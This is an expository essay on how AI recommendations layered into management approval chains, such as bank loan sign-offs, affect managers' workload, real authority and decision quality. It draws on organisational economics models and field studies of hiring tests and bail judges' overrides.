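# AI recommendations in management hierarchies: approval, escalation and accountability

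## What were managers' approvals and escalations for?

A management hierarchy arranges people in levels, so that those at one level can direct, approve or overrule the work of those below. Large organisations rely on it for decisions that no employee may take alone, such as hiring someone, settling an insurance claim or lending money. An employee proposes what to do, and the proposal takes effect only once the approvers, whose agreement the rules require, accept it. When someone is unable or not authorised to decide a case, an escalation pathway determines who higher up receives it.

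Many organisations have added AI systems to these chains to recommend what to do in particular cases. In the simplest arrangement, the people, levels and signatures stay the same. Whether a manager's check then becomes redundant or becomes more work depends a good deal on what the check was for.

### One loan, three levels

In an invented but ordinary case, the owner of a bakery asks her bank for $80,000 to fit out a second shop. A loan officer visits the first shop, goes through the accounts, watches the morning queue and writes a file proposing a loan of $70,000 over five years. The branch manager sends him back to redo the forecast because he has missed that a supermarket with its own bakery is about to open on the same street. He returns with a proposal for $60,000. The branch manager can approve only loans of up to $50,000 on her own, so the case goes to the credit committee, a group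 of senior lenders who see applications from forty branches. They know that the bank has already lent a lot to food shops in that city, so they ask for a personal guarantee before approving the loan.

Now the lender adds an AI system to the chain and changes nothing else. When the officer uploads his file, the system puts an estimated 6% chance of default, a recommendation to lend $60,000 over five years, and a paragraph of reasons at the top. The officer, the branch manager and the committee all see this, and each still has to agree, under the same limits as before. "Layering" means adding a recommendation to an existing chain of approval in this way, without changing the levels, the limits or the signatures.

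Current designs for credit systems look much like it. *CredWise* (2026) describes a system that assembles a prediction, passages of bank policy, explanations and financial analytics into a package for a human reviewer, who makes the lending decision. In the loan scenario of *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a model estimates the likelihood of default and recommends approval or denial. A loan officer or risk manager then approves or overrides, allowing for circumstances such as a recent change of job. (An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation.)

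The bakery's file now holds a prediction, the 6%, which is a statement of how likely something is, and a recommendation, "Lend $60,000". The decision is what the bank does. Getting from the prediction to the recommendation requires choosing how much risk the bank will bear and on whose behalf, so two banks could accept the same 6% and recommend opposite things. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) distinguishes evaluating a predictor from authorising a policy that allocates loans based on its predictions, since better prediction need not leave every group of borrowers better off. A branch manager who has checked that 6% is about right has therefore not yet checked the recommendation.

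### What the levels did

The approval chain for the bakery's loan passed information between people who knew different things, caught an error, handled a case outside the normal limits, and established who would be accountable for the result.

The classic account of the first job is the information-processing view of organisations. Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, set out to explain why uncertain work goes with particular organisational forms. He started from the economist Herbert Simon's point that people can take in and weigh only so much information. The more uncertain a task, the more information people have to process while doing it. Rules are enough for predictable work, but when a case falls outside them, the employee refers it to a superior with a wider view. This works as long as such cases are rare. As they multiply, managers become overloaded, and the organisation must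 either reduce the information it needs to process or build more capacity to process it, for example by buying information systems. On this view, software that reads loan files and proposes an answer looks like extra capacity, so one would expect it to reduce managers' workload.

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that information technology would lead to the demise of middle management, a forecast that Crowston and Malone (1987), in *Information Technology and Work Organization*, treat as the start of decades of speculation. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, reviewed the evidence and found it contradictory. Interviews in 19 insurance companies pointed to fewer levels of management after computerisation, while a study of 254 city, county and state governments found more. At one shoe manufacturer, clerical staff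 fell by 17% and managerial staff rose by more than 22%. Pinsonneault and Kraemer suggested that the outcome depended on who controlled the computers and the organisation's other decisions, with top managers using the technology to reduce the number of middle managers and middle managers using it to increase that number. The forecast assumed that middle managers mostly linked the top of the firm to its operations, but researchers who expected middle management to grow replied that relaying messages was only a small part of the job.

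Managers also have a validation role, which is to check other people's proposals. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) gives an unusually detailed record of this role at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, in 2010 and 2011. Loan officers gathered facts in the field, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then reviewed the file, taking under five minutes on average. The committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided, but they changed the amount in 92% of the loans they approved. The average change, up or down, was 17% of the average request. The rejection rate alone would therefore understate the committees' influence. The figures don't show how many of the changes were improvements,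 but the increases and cuts nearly cancelled out, so the committees were not simply restraining over-generous officers.

The third job of approvals and escalations is to handle exceptions. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed why a firm would want most cases to be settled at the bottom. Finding the person who knows the answer to a problem is costly, so a firm does better when production workers learn the common, easy problems and specialised problem solvers handle the rare, hard ones. On this account, escalation is the normal way for a firm to ration its scarcest knowledge, and it works only if somebody at the bottom can tell that a case is hard. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models which tasks in a hierarchy a firm should hand to AI, but it leaves out a full account of this upward referral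 and the allocation of accountability.

At BancaMia the committees failed to reach a decision on about 11% of ordinary applications. They could then send the officer out for more information or refer the case to a regional manager. Referral was expensive because a regional manager earned four to eight times an officer's base wage and supervised between 15 and 80 offices. The regional manager also had to judge the file without the officer who had seen the business. The committee earned its bonus on every loan issued, whoever had approved it, so it had some incentive to leave the work of deciding to the regional manager.

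Paravisini and Schoar ran a randomised trial that bears on why these cases were escalated. Over four months in eight branches, they randomly assigned loan applications to one of three procedures. Committees either saw no credit score, saw one from the start, or recorded an interim decision first, knowing that they would see the score straight afterwards. The score was a prediction of default, with no proposal attached, which the bank's model calculated from information already in the file. When committees saw the score, the share of applications left undecided fell by more than 40%. In the interim-decision group, three quarters of this reduction came before anyone had seen the score, and the committees then kept their decisions. The total number of loans did not change, so the committees had taken over decisions that would otherwise have needed a regional manager or a second round of enquiry.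 Default rates fell in the pilot branches compared with similar branches elsewhere.

So the committees could have decided some of these cases all along. Paravisini and Schoar could not establish exactly why they hadn't. One possibility they raise is that members did not want to risk their reputations on impressions they could not defend if the loan went bad, and a score gave them evidence to cite. The study covered one bank, which used a simple statistical score long before today's systems. Still, it is good evidence that people escalate cases because they are reluctant to decide them, as well as because the cases are difficult.

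The fourth job is fixing who is responsible, which banking supervisors treat as a separate purpose. *General credit risk management* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, calls for approval at the appropriate level of management and for an audit trail that identifies the individuals or committees who gave input and those who made the decision. Banks should designate who has final authority to approve a credit and match that authority to the person's expertise. They typically combine single signatures, joint signatures and committees, depending on the size and nature of the loan. Exceptions to policies or limits should go promptly to a manager who can act on them. The underlying principles date from about 2000, and the Committee revised them in April 2025 in its *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk*. In a layered chain, the AI recommendation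 is also an input, but no individual or committee takes responsibility for it as the officer does for his file.

### Who signs and who decides

A manager's signature shows that she had the right to decide, but it is weaker evidence that she made the decision herself. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they explain how different people can hold them. A manager can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. But if she knows much less about the case than he does, and they want roughly the same things, reversing it is more likely to do harm than good, so she does better to rubber-stamp it. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

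Their model makes this precise. Let *E* be the probability that the manager has informed herself about a case, and *e* the probability that the subordinate has. *B* is the value to her of the best option. The subordinate's favourite option is worth a fraction α of that to her on average, so α measures how far their interests agree. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

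where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own effort to learn about the case. The left-hand term covers the cases she understands, in which she picks what she likes best. The middle term covers the cases she does not understand and the subordinate does, in which his proposal goes through.

A hypothetical example shows how a manager can lose much of her control with little effect on results. Suppose the subordinate is informed in nine cases out of ten and α is 0.8. A manager who informs herself about half her cases gets 86% of the best possible result, before counting her effort. If she has so much work that she can examine only one case in ten, she still gets about 75%. Her control over outcomes has fallen by four fifths, but the results have fallen by only about an eighth. She approves files she has barely read because of her workload, not laziness, and she may not notice the loss.

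Besides overload, Aghion and Tirole point to a wide span of control (many people reporting to one manager), urgency, and superiors who can intervene only if they all agree. They also observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually end up rubber-stamping if they wait for the finished document before getting involved. An approver in a layered chain who first sees a case with a recommendation already attached is in a similar position.

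Giving up control can also benefit a manager, because a subordinate who expects his proposals to stand has more reason to investigate properly. Aghion and Tirole count this initiative as the manager's main gain. It seems unlikely to carry over to software, since a credit model's analysis of the bakery does not become more thorough when the branch manager promises not to intervene.

The loss of control does carry over. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. Suppose the bakery's file arrives with two options, a loan of $60,000 over five years or a refusal, and plausible reasons for preferring the loan. The committee is free to lend half now and half once the new shop has traded for six months, but it may never think of doing so.

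Park adds that part of this authority may sit outside the organisation, with the company that supplies the model. He gave language models 20 management scenarios with two options each and tested whether a change in the circumstances would reverse the recommendation. He compared a version of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. These experiments measured what the models recommend, not what managers then do, but they suggest that a bank can keep full responsibility for its loans when a supplier has already settled some of the trade-offs.

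Real authority can also move without any change to the software. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI system that recommends how to divide work among staff. In one arrangement, staff can question its recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations take effect by default, and employees must justify any override. They distinguish this kind of authority from reliance, because staff may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting that it should direct them. In their view, responsibility stays with the people and organisations that set up, run and oversee the arrangement. The bank could make the same switch without changing the branch manager's $50,000 signing limit, by adding a rule that she must write a paragraph whenever she departs from the recommended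 amount and nothing when she agrees.

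## Does AI save managers' time or give them more to check?

An AI recommendation can spare a manager some cases, because staff can now settle them without her help. It can also bring her new ones, because someone has to judge whether the recommendation is right. At BancaMia, the credit score spared the committees some cases and added little checking, because it came with no proposal for anyone to approve. The branch manager with the bakery's file does have a proposal to check, so her workload depends on how many cases stop reaching her and how long she spends checking the rest.

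### How many workers can one expert serve?

Garicano's account of escalation is based on a shortage of expert time. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) explain that people can use the same knowledge repeatedly, but whoever holds it has limited time.

Xu, Hou and colleagues model this idea in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025, revised March 2026). In their two-level firm, junior workers handle the cases, and senior experts represent the middle managers who deal with exceptions and check quality.

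Cases range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1, and nobody knows in advance how hard a case will be. A worker with knowledge *x* can solve any case up to difficulty *x*, so *x* is also the share of cases she solves alone. She takes the remaining 1 − *x* to an expert, who always knows the answer and needs *t* units of time to explain it. One unit is the time a worker spends on a case. Each worker therefore uses up (1 − *x*)*t* of an expert, and the span of control, the number of workers per expert, is

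span = 1 / ((1 − *x*)*t*).

The firm chooses how knowledgeable its workers should be. It pays a worker *w* + ½*kx*², where *w* is the market price of a unit of work time and *k* is the premium for knowledge. Because *x* is squared, each extra bit of knowledge costs more than the last. An expert, who knows everything, earns *w* + ½*k*. Hiring slightly better workers raises the wage bill at the rate *kx* and saves expert time worth (*w* + ½*k*)*t*. The firm does best where the two are equal, which gives

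*x* = (*k* + 2*w*)*t* / (2*k*).

So when consulting an expert takes a long time, the firm hires workers who seldom need to.

Only the ratio of *w* to *k* matters here, so let both be 1, and let *t* be 0.4. If a case takes a worker an hour, a consultation takes the expert 24 minutes. The formula gives *x* = 0.6, so workers solve 60% of cases themselves, and one expert serves 6.25 workers. For every hundred cases, the expert spends 16 hours on the 40 that workers bring her.

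### What a sign-off costs

If an AI system helps the workers solve 80% of cases while their own knowledge stays the same, only 20 cases in a hundred now reach the expert. Her time falls from 16 hours to 8, and the span doubles to 12.5. This extension is an illustration, not a result from Xu and colleagues.

Suppose the firm also wants the expert to sign off on each of the 80 cases that workers solved with the AI system. If checking takes her 0.1 units, or six minutes, per case, the sign-offs take 8 hours. This brings her total back to 16 hours and her span back to 6.25, which cancels the whole gain. If a tenth of the 80 are wrong and she has to decide them again at 24 minutes each, her total rises to just over 19 hours and her span falls to about 5.2. She is then busier than she was without the AI system, even though workers get nine in ten of those cases right.

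The result depends heavily on checking time. If checking took three minutes a case, with no errors, the span would be about 8.3. If checking a recommendation took as long as deciding the case from scratch, the span would be 2.5.

The time an expert spends on each case also limits how many workers she can serve, however good the system becomes. If workers never need to escalate anything but she still spends six minutes on every case, she can serve at most ten. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) finds a similar pattern with a different model, in which spans widen at first and then level off if the remaining decisions keep taking supervisors the same amount of time. It proposes testing whether review time per subordinate persists after a firm automates routine work. That would require records from comparable workflows before and after the change. The comparison could still mislead,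 because firms tend to give harder work to more skilled supervisors.

Most of the time that sign-off takes in the illustration goes to cases the expert never used to see. Before the AI system arrived, workers settled 60 of every 100 cases without her. Under the sign-off rule, she checks all 60, along with the 20 that the system newly enables them to solve. Xu and colleagues use a narrower rule for this kind of assistance. Their workers can vouch for anything within their own knowledge, so experts check only the 20 cases beyond it. With the same checking time and the same one-in-ten error rate, the expert spends just under 11 hours per 100 cases and the span is about 9.3. The system saves her time because each six-minute check replaces a 24-minute consultation.

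Xu and colleagues show that this kind of assistance is worthwhile as long as checking and correcting a case takes less expert time, on average, than a consultation would. In the example, the system could be wrong in almost three quarters of the newly solved cases and still be worth using. Which cases go to the approver matters more here than how often the system errs, and she gets a great many in a layered chain where everyone still has to agree to everything.

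### Why the time saved may not stay saved

The span of 9.3 assumes that the firm keeps the same workers. But when hard cases take less expert time, the firm has less reason to pay for workers who can solve them without the expert, so in the model it hires people who know less. In the example, their knowledge is about 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the span falls back to 6.2, slightly below where it started. Labour costs per case are about 7% lower than before, but the saving comes from cheaper junior staff, and the experts are still as busy.

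Xu and colleagues work through this adjustment for four ways of deploying AI. It can automate, meaning that it does a piece of work by itself, or augment, meaning that it helps a person do it, and the firm can use either at the level of the workers or of the experts. The last column of the table applies their formulas to the example above as the AI system covers more ground, with a one-in-ten error rate throughout. (For automation at worker level it also assumes that redoing a failed case takes 57 minutes, since in the model checking and redoing together must take longer than doing the case by hand.)

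| Deployment | What the AI system does | Who checks it | Worker knowledge | Span in the example, starting from 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, worker level | Completes the easier cases | Workers check every output and redo the failures | Rises | Widens from the start, and experts disappear once the system does about half the cases |
| Augmentation, worker level | Helps workers with cases beyond their knowledge | Experts check those cases | Falls | Dips to 6.0, then widens to about 9 |
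| Automation, expert level | Answers workers' questions in place of an expert | Experts check every case done on its advice | Falls | Drops to about 3.8 on adoption, then widens to about 9 |
| Augmentation, expert level | Helps experts answer faster | Experts, who go back to the slow method when it is wrong | Falls | Dips to 6.0, then widens to about 27 |

The dip in the two augmentation rows occurs because AI reduces the time an expert spends on each case but increases the number of cases that reach her. Without AI, she spends 24 minutes on each of 40 cases in a hundred, or 16 hours. If AI brings the average down to 20 minutes, the firm hires workers who bring her 50 cases, and she spends 16 hours and 40 minutes. If it brings the average down to a little over 8 minutes, workers bring her 79 cases, but the total falls to about 11 hours. Early improvements mostly change whom the firm hires,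 while later ones save enough time per case to outweigh the extra cases.

Automation at worker level is different because workers do the checking. They have to know at least as much as the AI system to tell when it is wrong. The firm also needs fewer of them, which makes it cheaper to hire well. The span may narrow at first because the number of workers falls faster than the number of experts. It widens later because the better workers rarely ask for help. Oddly, fewer AI errors lead the firm to want workers who know more, because with less rework it employs fewer people and can afford to pay each of them more.

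For a bank, this means the same software could save branch managers time or give them more to check. If it drafts routine files and loan officers correct the drafts, the officers do the extra checking. If it helps inexperienced officers put together loans they don't fully understand, the branch manager has to do it.

Xu and colleagues say the span narrows and later widens in all four deployments, and they conclude that firms which remove managers early risk a bottleneck in exceptions and quality control. In their proofs, however, automation at worker level narrows the span only if a consultation takes less than *k*/(*k* + 2*w*) of a unit, and augmentation, at either level, narrows it only if a consultation takes more. No single firm could therefore see the span narrow in all four deployments. In the example, the cut-off is a third of a unit, or 20 minutes, and a consultation takes 24 minutes,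 so augmentation narrows the span and automating the workers' tasks never does.

The size of the contraction also varies. Few firms would notice a fall from 6.25 workers per expert to 6.0. A fall to 3.8 would create a serious bottleneck, but it depends on an unlikely decision by the firm. The firm adopts the system when it can answer only about 40% of cases, and at the same time replaces workers who can solve 60% on their own with much cheaper ones who can solve 21%. The model assumes this replacement is immediate and has no cost. A real bank would have to dismiss experienced loan officers and hire novices to use a system that knows less than the officers do. If it kept its officers and waited for a better system, it would avoid most of the drop.

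The model also leaves out AI's most familiar benefit, speeding up work people already know how to do. Xu and colleagues add this in an appendix, for the case where AI augments workers. If the gain in speed is modest, the span still narrows and then widens. If it is moderate, the span widens before it narrows. If it is large, the span only widens, until the firm consists entirely of fully knowledgeable workers and has no experts. In this version the firm wants more knowledgeable workers because they can use the extra speed on more cases.

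As evidence for the early narrowing, Xu and colleagues cite research in which junior employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI while senior employment held steady or rose. Their model predicts fewer juniors per senior in the early stage, but the same would happen if firms had simply stopped recruiting, regardless of how managers spent their time. The employment figures therefore can't show that checking is the cause.

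### Models in which nobody has to check

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, start from the same theory but get different results, largely because the AI in their model never produces a wrong answer that looks right. A case beyond the AI's knowledge goes to someone who knows more or remains unsolved. The manager therefore spends time on requests for help and none on checking.

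Ide and Talamàs model a whole economy in which people differ in how much they know. The less knowledgeable become workers and the more knowledgeable become "solvers", who help with the hard cases. Better workers end up with better solvers. AI then adds a very large number of agents, all with the same knowledge. Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous AI, which can take on cases by itself as well as give advice, with AI that can only advise.

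The effect of autonomous AI depends largely on whether it knows as much as a typical worker or a typical solver. Basic AI, at the level of a worker, takes over routine work and draws the most knowledgeable solvers into supervising it. The remaining human workers have to get help from less knowledgeable solvers, some of whom were recently workers. Advanced AI, at the level of a solver, instead moves some human solvers back to routine work.

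AI can also widen or narrow spans. In the numerical example behind Ide and Talamàs's charts, a request for help takes half a unit of the solver's time. Their formulas imply that before AI the number of workers per solver runs from 2 at the bottom of the range to about 8.5 at the top. When AI that can solve 42.5% of cases arrives, the best solvers switch to supervising AI agents because the agents are cheap, but each can manage only about 3.5 of them because they need help so often. If the AI can solve 85% of cases, a solver can supervise about 13 agents, and everyone who is still a solver has a wider span than before.

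The figure of 13 agents does not include any sign-off. If each case that an agent completes also needs a check of 0.1 units, as in the earlier illustration, the number of agents falls to about 6.

Advice-only AI looks closer to the bank's arrangement, in which the system recommends and people decide. Ide and Talamàs find that it helps the least knowledgeable people most, since it solves cases for them without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI, because keeping people in charge of every case leaves some computing capacity idle. The model can't show the benefit of people catching the AI's errors, because it assumes the advice is never wrong.

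Banerjee and colleagues account for error as a monetary cost. In their substitution model, each task goes to whichever person or AI system can do it at the lowest risk-adjusted cost. For AI, that includes a share of training costs, the cost of running the system, and allowances for unreliability, rule violations and reputational damage. Because the cheapest option takes the whole task, a small change in cost can move work from people to AI all at once. People and AI share a task only if their costs tie or something else, such as a required minimum of human involvement, keeps both in place.

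In this model, AI leads to flatter hierarchies only under a "layer-redundancy condition". For any hierarchy deeper than the one that would be best with people alone, the firm must be able to remove a level of management without raising its lowest achievable cost once AI is available. Having fewer levels then means wider spans, more or less by arithmetic. A firm with 64 workers and three levels above them can give each manager four subordinates, but with two levels each manager needs eight. The condition assumes that a manager has time for eight. Banerjee and colleagues present the result as conditional, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast that AI will flatten firms.

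Managers also coordinate teams, and the need for this depends little on how hard any one case is. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (Libgober, 2026) models a headquarters with limited attention that has to keep track of its teams. Larger teams mean fewer units to follow, but they make it harder for each worker to adapt to local conditions. AI that simplifies the workers' environment makes larger teams worthwhile. If the technology instead increases headquarters' attention, smaller teams work better because headquarters can follow more of them. The bank's credit committee knew about the other food shops in the city when the branch didn't. A tool that tracks lending across forty branches could be a reason for the bank to have more and smaller units, each with its own manager.

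### Does the checking depend on AI making mistakes?

In Xu and colleagues' model, AI makes confident errors that look correct to anyone who doesn't know the subject. The error rate stays the same as the AI becomes able to do harder work, and the firm has a person check every AI output that the rules cover. If errors are actually disappearing, the extra checking might disappear too.

The evidence that Xu and colleagues cite for lasting errors dates from 2024. One study found that more capable language models could be wrong at least as often as weaker ones on certain kinds of task. In another, leading AI tools for legal research produced false material at rates above 17%. Developers have since replaced those models with much better ones, so these results are a poor guide to how often a recommendation is wrong at the end of 2026. Xu and colleagues also cite a mathematical result that a language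 model whose confidence matches its accuracy must make some errors of this kind. That suggests the rate won't reach zero, though it could still be very small.

In a second version of their model, Xu and colleagues let errors fall steadily as the system becomes more capable, instead of holding the error rate constant. The span still narrows at first under the right conditions. When the system is deployed at expert level, the pattern appears more fully than in the first version, because a more reliable system leads the firm to hire less knowledgeable workers.

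The earlier illustration supports this. In the version where the expert signs off all 80 cases and a tenth are wrong, the span is 5.2. If the AI system becomes perfect, the span rises to 6.25, the same as with no AI. Errors took about 3 of her 19 hours and routine sign-offs took 8. The rule that she must look at every case keeps her busy, and it can stay in place after the errors that justified it are gone.

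A firm that weighed the cost would drop the rule at some point as the AI became more accurate. In the example, a six-minute check costs 0.15 units of expert pay, where 1 is a worker's basic pay for the time one case takes. If the check catches every error and one recommendation in ten is wrong, checking is worthwhile when a missed error would cost more than about twice that basic pay. If one in a thousand is wrong, a missed error has to cost about 150 times that pay. At $30 an hour, the threshold rises from $63 to roughly $4,500. A bank could easily lose more than that on a bad $60,000 loan, so the branch manager's check might still be worthwhile with a very accurate system. Checking a $200 expense claim would stop being worthwhile at a much higher error rate.

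The firm could also check only some cases, if the AI system could flag the doubtful ones. Suppose it flagged 16 of the 80 cases, and these included all the errors. The expert would sign off only those 16, and the span would be about 7.8 instead of 5.2, with no change in the number of errors. Xu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that AI output carries no usable sign of doubt.

Their assumption that the person who checks always finds the error also favours checking. They cite work by Bastani and Cachon (2025) suggesting that reliable checking gets harder to arrange as AI improves, because it can cost more to keep people vigilant when there are fewer errors to find. An expert who misses half the errors spends as much time checking as one who finds them all, and the firm still bears half the losses.

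## Does a human approval still improve the decision?

Checking a recommendation takes time even when it doesn't improve the decision. It improves the decision only if the approver sometimes departs from the recommendation and is right often enough when she does. With several approvers, it also matters whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

An approver can err by accepting a bad proposal or rejecting a good one. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, showed that how an organisation arranges its approvers affects how often it makes each mistake. In their model of a hierarchy, a proposal must be accepted by one approver and then by another. If each accepts a given kind of proposal with probability *p*, and they judge independently, both accept it with probability *p*².

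Suppose each approver passes 20% of bad proposals and 90% of good ones. If a proposal needs approval from two of them, 4% of bad proposals and 81% of good ones pass. Sah and Stiglitz compared this arrangement with a "polyarchy", in which a proposal that one person rejects can still go to the other. With the same approvers, a polyarchy passes 36% of bad proposals and 99% of good ones.

The better option depends on how much the mistakes cost. The table uses a hypothetical bank with 100 loan applications. Eighty are good and would earn $5,000 each, and twenty are bad and would lose $30,000 each. The recommendation has the same error rates as an approver. The profits exclude the cost of anyone's time.

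| Arrangement | Bad loans passed | Good loans passed | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 90% | $240,000 |
| Two approvers, judging independently | 4% | 81% | $300,000 |
| Two approvers, both following the recommendation | 20% | 90% | $240,000 |
| Two approvers, both following it in half the cases and judging independently in the rest | 12% | 85.5% | $270,000 |
| Either of two approvers can accept | 36% | 99% | $180,000 |

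A second independent approval is worth $60,000 here because a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns. If a bad loan lost less than $11,250, requiring the second approval would reduce profit by turning away too many good customers.

When both approvers follow the same recommendation, the second signature adds delay but no protection. A more accurate recommendation would improve the bank's result just as much with one signature. The file would still show that two people agreed, making the decision look more closely scrutinized than it was.

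Adding a second AI system as a checker may not restore independence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time. A human and an AI reviewer did so 5.1% of the time, close to the 3.4% for two human reviewers. These figures count shared criticisms, most of which may be correct, so they are only a rough guide to shared mistakes. The reviewers also produced separate reviews, whereas in a layered chain the loan officer, the branch manager and the committee all read the recommendation before they judge the case.

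### Does seeing the recommendation first change the judgement?

People who state a view before seeing a recommendation often disagree with it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated how likely they thought something was and then saw an AI recommendation. Their initial judgements agreed with it in 62.5% of cases, with a correlation of only 0.23. They then gave it too little weight relative to their own opinion, as people also tend to do with human advice. An approver who records her view first therefore judges independently of the recommendation, but she may then ignore advice that would have improved her judgement.

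Having approvers record their own decision before they see the recommendation also lets the organisation see what they contributed. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this order in an experiment with workers who classified images and received recommendations that were right 85% of the time. If a worker sees the recommendation first and agrees, nobody can tell whether she followed it or would have chosen the same answer anyway. A bank has the same difficulty with a branch manager who signs off on the recommended $60,000. BancaMia's trial avoided this problem by having some committees record an interim decision before they saw the credit score.

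A recommendation can also change how readily people say yes without changing how well they distinguish good cases from bad. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured the two separately, calling readiness to say yes "criterion" and the ability to tell cases apart "sensitivity". An approver who passes 95% of good proposals and 32% of bad ones has about the same sensitivity as one who passes 90% and 20%, but is more lenient. In the experiment, 290 people in Britain judged whether a theme was present in a text. Some had no help, some saw a yes-or-no recommendation, and others explored the evidence without a recommendation. The title describes the result as equal performance with a hidden bias.

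A shared bias matters in a chain of approvals even if no approver becomes worse at the job. If a recommendation made both approvers as lenient as the one in the example, they would together pass 10% of bad proposals instead of 4%. The size of any such shift in a bank is uncertain, because online participants judging short texts have less reason to be careful than a lender with a bonus at stake.

AI assistance can still make a reviewer better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested it on court rulings against people who fail to respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers must check that the paperwork meets a set of requirements, such as that the request matches the original complaint. With an AI assistant that supplied citations, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. They became more precise, with no sign that they missed more. The citations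 let reviewers check the assistant's answers against the documents. A branch manager considering a loan to a bakery can't check a recommendation the same way, because no document shows whether the bakery will repay.

### Overriding a hiring test

Experiments can show that a recommendation influences people, but the value of an approval depends on how approvers use overrides at work. The best field evidence comes from hiring, bail and restaurant inspections, where the tools were much simpler than today's AI systems.

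In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms recruiting for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged their recruiting managers to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

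The main measure of success was how long people stayed. Among workers whose jobs had ended, half had stayed 99 days or less, including several weeks of paid training. Because the firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires made with and without it. The test increased the time people stayed by about a quarter. Managers who had a recommendation therefore did better than managers who didn't, even though they were free to ignore it.

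Managers ignored the test's recommendations fairly often. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions possible with their applicants and vacancies. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people she hired stayed 6% to 7% less time. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test.

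A manager might have good reasons for an exception, for instance if that month's green applicants interviewed badly. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm hired in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, though that estimate is imprecise. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. In the six firms that supplied figures on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

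The study's data showed hires but not job offers, a weakness its authors acknowledge. A manager whose green applicants all turned her down would therefore appear to have overridden the test. The results held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely. The managers also seldom supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A branch manager who sees her own loans go bad might do better.

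### Bail judges against the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges with the algorithm that advises them, whereas Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with one another. In the large American city studied, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The law allows the judge to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or a new arrest. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record, then recommends release or detention. Judges generally decide from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, so the work is much like approving a file.

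The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations (12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain). They still paid attention to the recommendations, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, which makes the two hard to compare. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared them at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest. Any remaining difference in misconduct reflects how well each identified the risky defendants.

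By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is wide. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

Luck doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. But the better judges would have been hard to spot in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience and political affiliations. The only background that clearly mattered was police work. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in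 the better group. A court that discouraged all its judges from overriding the algorithm would therefore restrain the better judges as well as the worse ones.

Public scrutiny did not improve judges' use of the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates barely changed. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards.

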